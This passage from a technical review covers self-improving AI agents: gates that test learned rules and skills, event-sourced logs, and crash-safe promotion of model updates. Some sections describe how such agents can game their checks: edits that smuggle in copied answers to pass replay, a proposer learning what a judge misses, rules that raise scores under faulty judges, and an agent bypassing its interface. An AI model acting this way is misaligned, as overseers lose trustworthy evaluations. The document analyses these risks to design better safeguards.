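*Scale and Selection* (Luo et al., 2026), a study of an agent that controls a robot through software, also found that accepting every revision made the agent worse within ten rounds. Keeping only revisions that beat the current version on the same cases raised its score on held-out simulated tasks from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds, with 100 trials per round. But a gate with too little evidence can leave the agent worse than it started. With only five trials per round, the final winner scored 47% on the held-out tasks, below the starting agent's 51%.

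However, in an experiment by Luo and colleagues on a simple pushing task, a learner that adopted every update did better than learners using either of two gates. In a separate test on a fixed series of updates, one of those gates rejected them all. Rejecting useful changes can do more harm than accepting some bad ones, as in the comparison of greedy acceptance with PACE.

### AutoRefine's two gates

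A rule can improve a score without working as intended. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what a candidate update does before testing whether it helps. The system compares failed and successful sessions and turns each lesson into a rule, a skill or a subagent. A rule governs a single decision, such as asking for an order number when a refund request lacks one. A skill is a procedure the agent follows itself, such as the steps for handling a return. A subagent is a separate helper with its own working notes that takes a defined job and reports back.

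Each candidate declares when it applies, what information it needs and how it finishes. The contract gate checks that it keeps to this declaration:

- For the order-number rule, it would try a refund request without a number, where the rule should act, and a question about opening hours, where it should not.
- For a skill, it runs the procedure with only the listed inputs and checks that it reaches a visible result.
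- For a subagent, it starts the helper afresh, withholds everything not on the list, and checks that it reports both success and failure correctly.

One subagent came from a travel-planning agent that kept choosing hotels after looking at only some of the options. The subagent must check every listing and may not report success after a partial search. The contract gate can confirm that the subagent follows these rules, but not that the agent plans better trips as a result.

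The replay gate tests that. It runs the agent with and without the candidate on the same cases. The correction set, $\mathcal{C}$, holds the failures behind the lesson and similar cases. The preservation set, $\mathcal{P}$, holds related successes, and cases that resemble the trigger but need no change. If $y_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $y_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the scores on case $x$, the candidate passes when

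$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \left[ y_{\text{new}}(x) - y_{\text{old}}(x) \right] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad y_{\text{new}}(x) \geq y_{\text{old}}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{P}$$

A repair is accepted only if it improves results on the failures and causes no measured loss on any protected case. When the agent later revises an accepted item, the new version has to pass the old version's cases as well as the new ones.

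Qiu and colleagues measured what each check contributes by removing them one at a time on 180 travel-planning tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AutoRefine | 80.6% |
| Without the contract gate | 75.0% |
| Without the protected cases | 70.0% |
| Without the replay gate | 64.4% |
| With no learned items at all | 34.4% |

The replay gate made a large difference, and a good part of it came from the protected cases. The contract gate's contribution is less certain, because a difference of 10 tasks in a single run could be chance. Ungated learning was still far better than no learning here but had no benefit in GRASP, so the value of a gate depends on how good the proposals are to begin with.

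In another experiment, three systems learned from the same 180 travel tasks and were tested regularly on other tasks. All started at 34%. AgentFactory, which saves its solutions as subagents, fell to 14% as its collection grew to 15 subagents, although it still used most of them. SkillOpt, which repeatedly rewrites a single skill, reached 77% and then dropped to 69% with its last rewrite. AutoRefine reached 90% after 60 tasks and stayed between 89% and 91%. The experiment shows that AutoRefine is stable but not why, because the systems differ in much more than their gates.

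The checks take a lot of computation and time. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, AutoRefine solved 73.6% and SkillOpt 67.5%, but AutoRefine used 2.8 times as many tokens to build its collection and took three times as long. This extra work happens while the agent is learning, so it is easier to justify for lessons that the agent will use often.

### Choosing the protected cases

AutoRefine chooses protected cases by looking for successes close to the change, while the Harness does not rank them by relevance. Close cases are more likely to reveal damage where the designer expects it, but a broad sample is better at finding unexpected damage. For the order-number rule, AutoRefine might protect other refund emails and miss the questions about opening hours, unless it identified those as cases where the rule should not apply.

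Two cases are too few for a broad sample. If a rule damages one task in ten, two randomly chosen tasks will reveal it only 19% of the time. It takes 29 tasks to raise that to 95%. But if the gate rejects any loss, each extra case adds a chance of a false alarm. If random variation makes each case look worse 5% of the time, the gate will reject a harmless rule about 10% of the time with two protected cases and 77% of the time with 29. A gate that uses many protected cases therefore has to repeat each one or allow some losses.

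Some systems set the limit for groups of cases instead. *ESCROW* (2026), which maintains agents for office work governed by company policies, requires each category of task to stay close to its original pass rate. It re-runs a changing sample of old cases, so it enforces the limit exactly on the sampled cases and leaves the rest for a later round.

*SkillCycle* (2026) counts gains and losses on ALFWorld's household tasks. It accepts a rewritten skill if the gains outnumber the losses overall and no affected family of tasks has a net loss. Two of ten proposals passed, one with seven gains and five losses and the other with seven gains and three losses. AutoRefine's rule would have rejected both if the lost tasks had been among its protected cases. *SkillCycle* rejected a rewrite with three gains and six losses, and another that gained one success in one family but lost two in another. Counting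 by group lets more improvements through but also breaks some tasks that used to work. That may be acceptable for opening-hours questions, but the shop would want a strict rule for anything that moves money.

### Rules that pass alone and do harm together

In one run of the Harness study, performance fell as the agent collected more rules, even though every rule had passed its own test. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna with the Harness scored 0.017 higher on task completion than the same model without it in the first quarter of the run, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. The average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and the text the model processed per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without the Harness.

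Tayebati and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. With so many rules, the agent may have trouble finding or attending to the ones that matter. Or rules that are sensible separately may conflict. For example, one rule might require the shop's agent to keep replies short, while another requires it to quote the full returns policy.

Other work supports both. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reviews a controlled test of how often a model picked the right skill from a library. Accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which reports that test, treats size and similarity as partly separate causes of failure, so a small library of easily confused skills can fail, and so can a large library of distinct ones. These results would predict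 only a mild loss from size alone at 70 rules.

The decline is only suggestive evidence. It comes from one of five runs for which the study reports changes over time, and a trend this strong would appear by chance in at least one of five runs about 10% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of rules on AppWorld grew from 10 to 47 without a clear decline.

The Harness has a check intended for this kind of harm. It replays every saved session under the full set of active rules, and the set fails if any session loses at least 0.05 on any measure. The check missed the decline for up to three reasons:

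- It covers only saved sessions, which are the ones in which something had gone wrong. The decline appeared across all the tasks.
- It looks for a drop of 0.05 on a single case. The average had shifted by only about 0.03, and a small loss on many tasks can stay below the limit on every one.
- A replay may not recreate the original conditions. If the live agent failed because it opened the wrong rule file among many, it may open the right one during the replay.

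A better way to check for gradual decline would be to give some new tasks to the agent with all its learned rules and others to a copy with none, then compare the averages. Detecting a difference as small as 0.03 would take many tasks. The shop could run the check continuously by sending a small share of emails to the copy.

Limiting the size of the skill library also helps. GRASP's libraries average five skills, and once a library is full, the agent has to remove a skill before adding another. Several other systems never remove anything. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a robot system called ASPIRE checks a skill only when it enters the library, so the skill can later become outdated or misleading.

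Combining skills can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. Chen and colleagues warn that a skill that looks harmless can complete a harmful capability if the other parts are already installed. One skill that reads customers' addresses and another that sends files to outside partners may each pass every test but together leak the address list. To catch this, a check has to examine the whole set of skills when a new one is installed.

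Even a single round of changes can create an untested combination. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes several edits to its own prompts and control code. The system tests each edit separately and merges those that pass, but it doesn't test the merged version until the next round, when that version is already the incumbent. AutoRefine also judges its items one at a time, and Qiu and colleagues say that interactions between items would need joint replay.

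### Copied answers and HarnessEvolve's judge

Replay has the same weakness as PACE's reused questions, because a candidate that contains the answers can pass without being any better. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a separate judge. One agent does the tasks, a second evaluates the results, a third proposes changes to the prompts, tools and code, and a fourth acts as gatekeeper. This last agent is a language model that checks whether an edit contains questions the agent failed in training, together with their answers. It scores the edit from 0 to 1 and rejects it if the score is above 0.8. It also rejects an edit that adds more than five worked examples to any file. The proposer receives the reason for a rejection and can revise the edit up to three times.

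The judge is necessary because the next gate reuses the questions that prompted the edit, so copied answers would raise the score. An edit has to do well on that batch of 40, though with the published settings a tie is enough. It also may not lose more than 2.5 percentage points, or one question, on either of the two previous batches. At the end of each pass through the training data, the system picks the accepted version that scores best on a separate validation set, where copied answers should not help.

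On the company's own questions about telecom networks, the full system raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%, compared with 80.1% without the judge. This is evidence that the judge helps, but it comes from one model and one private dataset, and the version without the judge also had no limit on worked examples. Diagnosing errors by comparing failed attempts with worked solutions mattered much more, since accuracy fell to 57.8% without those solutions.

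A language model can recognise a copied answer that has been reworded, but its score is still a judgement, and the proposer could learn from its explanations what the model tends to miss. *SkillNEO* (2026) instead uses a program that searches new text for exact five-word sequences and distinctive values from the grader's private material. After a match, the program returns only a general message that does not reveal the answer. Its result is harder to dispute but easier to evade by rewording, so a careful system could use both methods.

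### What "independent" can mean

All these systems keep the check apart from the agent in some way, but they separate different things:

| System | Cases used in the test | What scores them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Saved sessions, including the failure behind the rule | The measures that raised the alarm, or the task's own check if available | Software outside the agent's tools |
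| AutoRefine | The failures behind the lesson, similar cases and nearby successes | The task's own evaluator | A fixed program |
| HarnessEvolve | The current batch, two earlier ones and a validation set | An evaluator with the correct answers, plus a judge for copied text | A separate gatekeeper and fixed limits |
| *Self-Harness* | The tasks behind the edit and others the proposer never sees | The benchmark's own checks | A fixed acceptance rule |

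Testing an edit on different data helps catch changes that fit only the cases they came from. In *Self-Harness*, the same model does the tasks and proposes the edits, so the check's independence comes from hidden tasks. An edit passes only if it improves results on the visible or the hidden tasks and lowers them on neither. Success rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The gains on the hidden tasks are probably somewhat inflated, because the gate used those same tasks to decide on every edit.

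A different judge protects against errors that the proposer and the evaluator share. The Harness is weak here because it usually uses the same measures to prompt a repair and to decide whether it worked. During development, its judges wrongly marked agents down for opening the Harness's own notes and rules. This error affected 14% of the explanations the team sampled, until new instructions to the judges reduced the rate to 0.17%. Under the faulty judges, a rule telling the agent to ignore its notes could have raised the agent's scores and passed. This problem does not affect the published results, because the benchmarks' own graders produced them.

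A second model may be a poor judge of a change. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), the "regression gate" is a language model that compares the old and new versions of a skill and estimates whether the new one keeps the useful rules. The gate can catch a deleted instruction, but it never runs the skill, so it can't measure what the change does. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise check each repair for supporting evidence, scope and consistency, but don't describe replaying earlier successes. Their agent still beat the best comparison method by 10 percentage points on τ²-bench, so a system can be useful without replay, though the result doesn't show how many working cases the repairs broke.

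Evidence for a change does not settle who has the authority to make it, a distinction Zhou and colleagues also draw. A team could have excellent hidden tests and an impartial judge and still let the agent install a rule that failed. A locked gate can also enforce a poor test, as the Harness did with its forward trial on Terminal-Bench.

The Harness goes furthest in withholding authority from the agent, but mainly by limiting its tools. The saved sessions and the journal are in the same workspace as the rules. Tayebati and colleagues assume the agent does not try to get around the interface, and none of their runs tested one that did.

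## An agent whose state is computed from its log: Regimes on ActiveGraph

The Self-Healing Harness keeps its rules in one set of files and its record of promotions in another, so the two can disagree. Software built with event sourcing avoids this by using its journal, usually called the event log, as the only official record. It computes its current state by applying the log's entries in order. ActiveGraph runs agents this way. Regimes is an improvement loop that runs on ActiveGraph and records every proposal, test result and promotion as a log entry.

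### State as the result of a log

Fowler (2005) illustrates the idea in *Event Sourcing* with a program that tracks ships. An event-sourced version saves every arrival and departure and replays them to work out where a ship is, whereas an ordinary version stores each ship's current port and overwrites it when the ship moves.

The shop's agent could have a log with four entries:

| Entry | Content | Live adapter after applying it |
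|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promote version 7 | Version 7 |
| 2 | Propose version 8 | Version 7 |
| 3 | Promote version 8 | Version 8 |
| 4 | Roll back to version 7 | Version 7 |

The log is append-only, so promoting version 8 adds an entry, and so does rolling it back. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing*, a guide for software architects, calls an entry that undoes an earlier one a compensating event. After entry 4 the agent runs version 7 again, but the log still records that version 8 was live. If a customer complains about a promise from that period, staff can apply only the first three entries to see which version made it.

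The system also has to keep every file that the entries refer to. If someone has deleted version 8's weights, the system can't use an entry that promotes version 8 to rebuild the agent.

Reading a long log from the start is slow, so event-sourced programs often save a snapshot of the state, perhaps every night, and apply only the later entries to it. The snapshot just saves time, because the program can always rebuild it from the log. Another drawback of event sourcing is that old entries stay in the log for good, so new software must still read formats that its developers have replaced. Microsoft warns that the extra complexity is not justified for most systems.

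### What ActiveGraph records

ActiveGraph is the work of Yohei Nakajima, an investor who created the early autonomous agent BabyAGI in 2023. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how ActiveGraph computes an agent's current state from its log. The state is a graph, a set of objects and the links between them. Small programs called behaviours run when relevant objects appear in the graph. A behaviour may call a language model, and it adds its results to the log. This changes the graph and may set off other behaviours.

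Each log entry has an identifier, a type, content, a time and the name of whatever produced it. Most also record the earlier entry that caused them. In one demonstration, an agent researched three companies and wrote a memo on each, which took 103 model calls and produced 671 log entries. A reader who doubts a claim about a company's revenue can follow the links between entries back to the source document and the model call that extracted the claim.

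The log also records changes to the agent itself. In the conference talk *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*, Nakajima (2026) gives the example of a prompt edited several times. The log keeps every edit, while the graph shows the current version. An operator can set a policy for each type of change, for example letting the agent add a source article freely but requiring a person's approval to edit a prompt. The log also keeps rejected proposals, which makes later attempts less likely to repeat them.

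A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so running the agent again would not reliably rebuild its state. ActiveGraph therefore saves every reply from a model or tool. It files a model's reply under a hash of the whole request, including the prompt, the model's name and the tool definitions. During log replay, ActiveGraph uses the saved reply for any request with the same hash instead of making a new call. Fowler recommended something similar for outside data such as exchange rates, because a program that replays a 5 December event on 20 December needs the rate from 5 December.

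Log replay has two modes. The permissive mode makes a new call if a request no longer matches a saved one, for example because someone has edited the prompt. The strict mode re-runs the behaviours, compares the entries they produce with the recorded ones, and stops at the first difference. This can expose code that depends on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

An operator can also fork a run by copying the log up to any entry and continuing from there with a different setting. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, saved replies cover the first 149 steps, and the operator pays only for the rest. Nakajima suggests using forks to compare a candidate with the incumbent from the same starting point.

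### What log replay cannot reproduce

Log replay can rebuild a past state, but continuing from that state is harder. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, tested this on 5,540 logs from earlier ActiveGraph experiments. The study considered cutting each log at every possible point, which gave 317,296 cuts. The state could be rebuilt at all of them, but the prospects for continuing the run varied:

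- At 50% of the cuts, the agent had not yet called a model, so it could simply carry on.
- At 38%, it could carry on only if the system served the saved replies and did not repeat the calls.
- At 11%, the log held a request without its reply. Nobody could tell from the log up to that point whether the call had gone through.

The same logs included 121 real forks. All 16,625 copied entries matched the originals, which is good evidence that ActiveGraph copies logs correctly. But every fork split off before the agent called a model, so they provide no evidence about forks made after that point. A separate test forked after one call to a stand-in for a model and did not repeat the call.

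Like rollback, log replay doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world. It can add to them, because outside systems can't distinguish a replayed request from a new one. The shop would have to switch off its payment connection during log replay, or customers might receive their refunds twice. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system at Amazon that rewinds by adding an entry to the log and restoring the files the agent changed, but cannot undo a web request.

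A replay that always gives the same result can also hide a flaw. Suppose two behaviours react to the same email, one marking it as urgent and the other as routine. The one that runs second decides the outcome. ActiveGraph runs behaviours in a fixed order, so every replay gives the same result, and the conflict may go unnoticed until a developer changes the order.

### The four gates in Regimes

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested the improvement loop on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The agent searches a history for relevant messages and passes them to a reader, the model that writes the answer. The reader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with fixed weights.

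The loop first sorts the agent's failures by cause. The most common cause it can address determines which part of the agent it may change. Usually the right messages had reached the reader and it still answered wrongly, so the loop edited the reader's instructions. If useful messages had been left out for lack of space, the loop could change how the agent ranked or arranged them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the candidate changes, and each candidate had to pass four gates in order:

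1. **Static check.** A program inspects the candidate without running it. The code may use only approved libraries and must have the expected form, and an edit to the reader's instructions may add at most 2,000 characters.
2. **Sandbox run.** The system runs the candidate in isolation and rejects it if it crashes.
3. **In-sample test.** The agent answers the 50 questions that the loop used to diagnose its failures. The type of failure under repair must become less common, and overall accuracy must not fall.
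4. **Held-out test.** The agent answers 100 other questions with the candidate installed, and again with only that candidate removed. The system promotes the candidate if the change in accuracy reaches a set threshold.

The threshold in these runs was 0.0, so a tie was enough to pass, which is even more lenient than greedy acceptance. A useless candidate that changes 10 answers at random has a 62% chance of passing, compared with 38% under greedy acceptance. The rule also doesn't correct for repeated use of the same held-out questions, which PACE and SEA try to do.

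### Modest gains and a gate that rejected little

Nakajima ran the loop five times, each time with a different random split of the questions. The splits take their names from the random seeds that produced them. These are the results on the 100 held-out questions:

| Split | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
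| 11 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The average gain is 6 points. Only the gains on splits 5 and 7 are individually statistically significant, and only the gain on split 5 remains significant after correcting for five tests. The splits share the same pool of 500 questions, so they are not fully independent. Still, accuracy rose on all five, and a modest real improvement is the most likely explanation. When a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the candidates, the loop made similar gains on splits 5, 7 and 23 but promoted nothing on the other two.

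Across the five runs, the model wrote 44 candidates. The static check rejected 1, the in-sample test rejected 27 and the held-out test rejected 2. The system promoted the other 14.

The held-out test passed 14 of the 16 candidates that reached it, so it did little of the filtering. The paper's abstract, however, says it rejected many candidates that helped only on the questions that prompted them, including nearly every change to how the agent ranks messages. Of the 13 ranking changes, the in-sample test rejected nine, the held-out test two and the static check one, and the remaining one was promoted. The in-sample test may already have removed most of the bad candidates, or the held-out test's threshold may have been too low to catch them.

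The paper also cites an earlier run in which accuracy rose by 18 points on the in-sample questions but by only 4 on the held-out ones. The gate accepted the whole edit, including an example about counting weddings that was specific to the questions the edit was based on, although Nakajima says the gate kept the overfitted part out. The held-out test gave a more realistic estimate of the gain but did not remove the part that failed to carry over.

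The gate also checks only total accuracy, so it can accept an edit that breaks individual tasks. In split 7, the promoted instructions told the reader to use the most recent value for any question that the benchmark labels as a knowledge update. That works for a question about someone's current address, but one question with this label asked how many times a user had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several occasions. The reader answered it correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. The gate accepted the edit because it fixed ten answers and broke only two.

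### Six promotions and almost no gain

Split 101 left the loop little to improve, since the agent failed only six of the 50 in-sample questions. The loop still made six promotions. One changed how the agent ranked messages and raised held-out accuracy by 0.05 when it was tested. The other five edited the reader's instructions, with these results:

| Edit | Held-out gain | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
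|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 0.07 | 9 | 2 |
| Third | 0.09 | 13 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 7 | 6 |

After all six promotions, accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.78 at the start. Nakajima attributes the small gain to later edits that reworked questions earlier ones had already addressed, and to the threshold of 0.0 that let those edits through. The loop also had no rule for stopping when progress stopped, so it continued until it ran out of failure types to work on.

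Nakajima proposes raising the threshold to about 0.02 and ending the run when gains from new promotions no longer exceed the usual random variation. He predicts that split 101 would then have stopped after the third edit, with its gain of 0.09, while split 5 would have kept all four of its promotions. Nobody has tested this. The higher threshold would help only partly, because for a useless candidate that changes 10 answers it would be no stricter than greedy acceptance.

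The comparison itself may have a deeper problem. According to the paper, each candidate is measured against the live version, which includes all earlier promotions. The score after one promotion should then be close to the score before the next. But the four gains in split 5 were 0.08, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, which would raise the starting accuracy of 0.78 to 1.09, above the maximum of 1.

Overlap between the edits does not explain this, because a later edit that repeats an earlier one should show a small gain over the live version. Nakajima reports that accuracy before each candidate stayed near 0.79, which does not explain what happened to the 0.09 that the third edit gained in split 101. In both splits, the result for the last promotion is also identical to that for the whole run, including the numbers of answers fixed and broken.

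The figures would make more sense if the gate had compared each edit with the agent's original instructions instead of the live version's. A gate like that can promote a candidate that is worse than the live version, as long as it is no worse than the original. If this inference from the published numbers is right, a higher threshold would not be enough, because the gate would first have to compare candidates with the live version.

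### An orderly record of a meaningless test

Nakajima found a similar fault during development. The system installed edits to the reader's instructions in one pipeline, but the evaluation used another. None of the edits could affect the score, so the loop rejected them all. The log would have shown a normal sequence of proposals, tests and rejections, and looked like good evidence that the loop could not repair this type of failure. The software's automated tests had all passed, and only expensive runs with real models revealed the fault.

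The in-sample gate rejected these edits because the failures did not become less common. The held-out gate could easily have promoted them, because it accepted ties and an edit with no effect should tie.

Replaying the log would not reveal such a fault, because it would repeat the same meaningless test. A developer could check for it with a deliberately harmful candidate, such as an instruction to answer every question with the word "banana". If the score does not drop sharply, the evaluation is not using the candidate. The evaluator could also record a hash of the instructions it used, and the controller could compare it with the candidate's hash.

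Log replay also can't recover information that was never logged. The two earliest Regimes runs saved only overall accuracy, not the answers to individual questions. Nakajima fixed this for the five later runs. Outsiders can recompute the published statistics from the saved results, but they can't replay the runs without the saved model replies, which are available only on request.

### One benchmark, one reader and no comparison without the log

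The measured gains come from one benchmark and one reader model. Nakajima also connected the loop to an agent that writes database queries, but the model already answered almost all of the test questions correctly, so the trial showed only that the loop can run on another task, not that it can improve performance there.

Some of the gain on LongMemEval-S may come from how another language model marked the answers. Every promoted edit to the instructions told the reader not to say it couldn't find an answer when the evidence was there, and the marking model may have given confident replies higher marks than hesitant ones.

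The diagnosis method is also hard to use outside a benchmark. To sort the failures, the loop needs a record of which messages contain the evidence for each answer, which a live agent does not have. The study did not test whether sorting the failures works better than just showing the failed questions to the model that writes the candidates.

The study also did not compare ActiveGraph with a system that keeps its state and its journal separately. Nakajima developed the runtime, built the loop and evaluated both. Nakajima acknowledges that a similar loop could run without event sourcing but would lose the audit trail and log replay. The four gates do not depend on event sourcing, so the shop could run the same tests with ordinary files and a separate journal, but it would have to keep the two in agreement.

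## One promotion interrupted by a crash, step by step

A promotion changes both the live state and the journal, and an ordinary computer can't change two separate files at the same instant. If the power fails between the two writes, an interval called the crash window, the journal won't match the live state. A designer can arrange the writes so that a recovery program can determine what happened and repair the mismatch.

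Agents often lack this kind of protection. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, checked widely used agents for 116 mechanisms described in operating systems textbooks and found that 65 were missing. The missing mechanisms included transactions, which make several changes take effect together or not at all, and audit records that the audited program can't alter.

### A crash after each step

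The following case is constructed. The shop's agent runs on two servers, each with version 7 of the adapter in memory. A controller on a third machine is replacing version 7 with version 8. A small file called the live pointer names the version a server must load when it starts or reloads. The journal identifies each version by its hash, shortened here to `3f9a` for version 7 and `c21e` for version 8. The promotion has six steps:

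1. The controller stores version 8 in a new file and computes its hash.
2. Version 8 passes two gates, a held-out test and a set of protected cases. The controller adds the results to the journal.
3. The controller adds an intention to the journal: replace `3f9a` with `c21e`.
4. The controller switches the live pointer from version 7 to version 8.
5. The controller adds a completion entry to the journal: `c21e` is live.
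6. The controller tells both servers to reload, and they load version 8.

Suppose the controller's machine loses power just after one of these steps, while the two servers keep running:

| Crash after | Latest journal entry about version 8 | Live pointer | Servers are running | What recovery should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Store and hash the file | None | Version 7 | Version 7 | Keep version 7 live, then test version 8 or delete it |
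| 2. Pass both gates | Gate results | Version 7 | Version 7 | Keep version 7 live and continue from step 3 |
| 3. Journal the intention | Intention | Version 7 | Version 7 | Switch the pointer, add the completion entry and reload, or cancel the promotion |
| 4. Switch the pointer | Intention | Version 8 | Version 7 | Add the completion entry and reload |
| 5. Journal the completion | Completion | Version 8 | Version 7 | Reload both servers |
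| 6. Reload the servers | Completion | Version 8 | Version 8 | Nothing |

The journal is the same whether the crash comes after step 3 or step 4, so the recovery program has to read the pointer to tell them apart. The journal and the pointer are both the same after step 5 as after step 6, so the program has to check which hash each server has loaded or reload both servers, which does no harm if they already have version 8.

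The completion entry records only that the pointer changed. So that an auditor can find out which version answered a particular customer, each server should also tell the controller each time it loads a version, and the controller should record the load in the journal.

If the gate has an error budget like Wu and colleagues', the controller must also journal the start of each test in step 2, because a test interrupted by a crash still counts against the budget.

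### Recording too late or too early

A simpler controller might skip recording its intention and write a single entry, "version 8 promoted", before or after switching the pointer. A crash between these two steps leaves the journal inconsistent with the live version. If the controller switched the pointer first, version 8 is live without any record of its promotion. If it wrote the entry first, the journal lists version 8 as promoted while version 7 is still live.

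Both mismatches can lead to a wrong decision about a later candidate, long after the crash. Suppose versions 7 and 8 answer 81 and 86 of 100 held-out questions correctly, and the next candidate, version 9, answers 83. The evaluator compares version 9 with whichever version the journal lists as live. If version 8 is live but its promotion is missing from the journal, the evaluator compares version 9 with version 7 and finds a gain of two points. Promoting version 9 then lowers the live score from 86 to 83. If the journal lists version 8 as promoted but version 7 is still live, the evaluator rejects version 9, although it would have raised the live score from 81 to 83.

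Rollback can also restore the wrong version. An operator who sees bad replies may undo the latest promotion in the journal. If version 8 went live without a record, the latest promotion listed is from version 6 to version 7, so the rollback installs version 6 instead of version 7. If the journal lists a promotion to version 8 that never happened, the rollback reinstalls version 7, which was live all along, and the operator may believe the fault is gone.

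An auditor investigating an improper refund promise may blame version 7 for something version 8 wrote, or the reverse. The mistake can also reach the training data. If the shop labels each corrected reply with the version that supposedly wrote it, one version's errors will count against the other.

The servers may also run different versions. After an unrecorded switch, both still have version 7 in memory. If one restarts overnight, it reads the pointer and loads version 8, while the other stays on version 7. A customer who asks the same question twice may then get two different answers, and the journal has no entry for the switch that caused the difference.

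Even an event-sourced system such as Nakajima's ActiveGraph, whose computed state always matches its log, would have to signal any server with an old adapter in memory to reload.

### Writing the intention first

The intention entry is an example of write-ahead logging, in which a system logs a change before making it. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a method of this kind for databases. The method requires the log entry to be on storage that survives a crash before the changed data may replace the old data there. A transaction counts as complete only when its log entries, including the commit entry, have reached that storage.

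After a crash, ARIES goes through the log in three passes:

1. The analysis pass finds the transactions that were unfinished at the time of the crash and the data that may be out of date.
2. The redo pass repeats every logged change that did not reach the disk, including changes by unfinished transactions. This brings the database back to its state at the moment of the crash.
3. The undo pass reverses the unfinished transactions, starting with the latest change.

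ARIES also logs each reversal and never undoes one. If the machine crashes again during recovery, the next attempt continues from where the last one stopped. Some older database systems could undo the same change several times, which Mohan and colleagues say caused severe problems for customers.

The shop's controller handles one promotion at a time, so its recovery is simpler, but the same rule applies. Once the intention is safely on disk, a crash should leave either version 7 or version 8 live. The intention names both versions, so the recovery program can recognise either.

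The intention has to identify a stored file, because retraining version 8 from a description may produce slightly different weights, which would have a different hash and would not have passed the gates. *LogAct* (2026), which applies shared logs to agents, also notes that recovery needs more than a log of an agent's inputs.

Some agent software already follows the write-ahead rule. Eisenach and colleagues' L3M allows only one process to add entries to an agent's log. That process stores the entries authorising a model call or a tool before starting the work. If the process dies, its next pass reads the log to determine what work remains.

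*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a study of the software around language models, gives a similar rule for tools that affect the outside world. If a crash leaves a tool call with a log entry but no result, the harness either tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call, or does not continue until a person has resolved the matter. The same caution applies to any part of a promotion that isn't safe to repeat.

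### A merge that happens twice

Switching the pointer to version 8 is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Merging an adapter into a model's weights is not idempotent, because each merge adds a change to whatever weights are already there.

Suppose one weight in the model is 1.00 and the adapter adds 0.10. The merge produces 1.10. The machine then crashes before the controller records that the merge is complete. The recovery program finds the intention, assumes that the work was never done, and merges again:

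$$1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10, \qquad 1.10 + 0.10 = 1.20$$

The model now has twice the intended change, and nobody has tested that version.

Mohan and colleagues deal with the same problem in databases. A log entry can record a new value, such as "set this field to 15", which is safe to repeat, or an operation, such as "add 5 to this field", which is not. Operations are still useful, partly because they can take less space. For example, an adapter is usually far smaller than the merged model.

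ARIES makes operations safe to repeat by numbering its log entries. Each page, or block, of the database stores the number of the latest entry applied to it. Recovery repeats an entry only if the page's stored number is lower than the entry's. Suppose the merge is entry 53. If the weights are marked 52, the recovery program adds 0.10 and changes the mark to 53. If they are already marked 53, it skips the merge.

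The mark and the weights have to reach the disk together. If the machine crashes after writing the weights but before writing the mark, the weights are already 1.10 but still marked 52, so the recovery program will add 0.10 again. A large model also takes time to write, so a crash can come after the controller has merged only 20 of 32 layers. A single mark for the whole model can't show which layers are finished, so each layer would need its own.

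For most agents, it is easier never to change the weights in place. The controller starts from the saved, unmerged model and writes the merged weights to a new file, so the result is 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10 however often it repeats the merge. It switches the pointer only after checking the new file's hash. A half-written file does no harm because no pointer refers to it, and the old version remains available for rollback.

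This approach needs space for a second copy of the model, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Databases have used a similar method called shadow paging, but Mohan and colleagues preferred to update data in place, partly because shadow copies took up space and caused disruption. Those drawbacks matter less for an agent that changes its weights a few times a day than for a database that handles many small changes at once.

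### Getting the writes onto the disk in order

Writing the intention before switching the pointer isn't enough if the disk stores the two changes in the opposite order. An operating system usually keeps new data in memory and writes it to disk later, often in a different order to save time. If only the controller's program dies, the operating system can still write the data to disk, but if the power fails, the data may be lost. Joshi's harness passes each journal entry to the operating system without forcing it to disk, so it is designed to survive a killed program but not necessarily a power cut.

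A program on Linux forces the data out by calling `fsync`, which flushes a file to the storage device and waits until this is done. *Crash Consistency*, an article for programmers by Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, points out two limitations. The device may keep the data in its own cache, which can also lose its contents in a power cut. Flushing a file also may not save its entry in the directory, the list of names programs use to find files, so the controller has to flush the directory separately.

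A careful switch therefore takes more operations than the six-step account suggests:

1. Flush version 8's file and the directory that contains it.
2. Add the intention to the journal and flush the journal.
3. Write the new pointer to a temporary file and flush that file.
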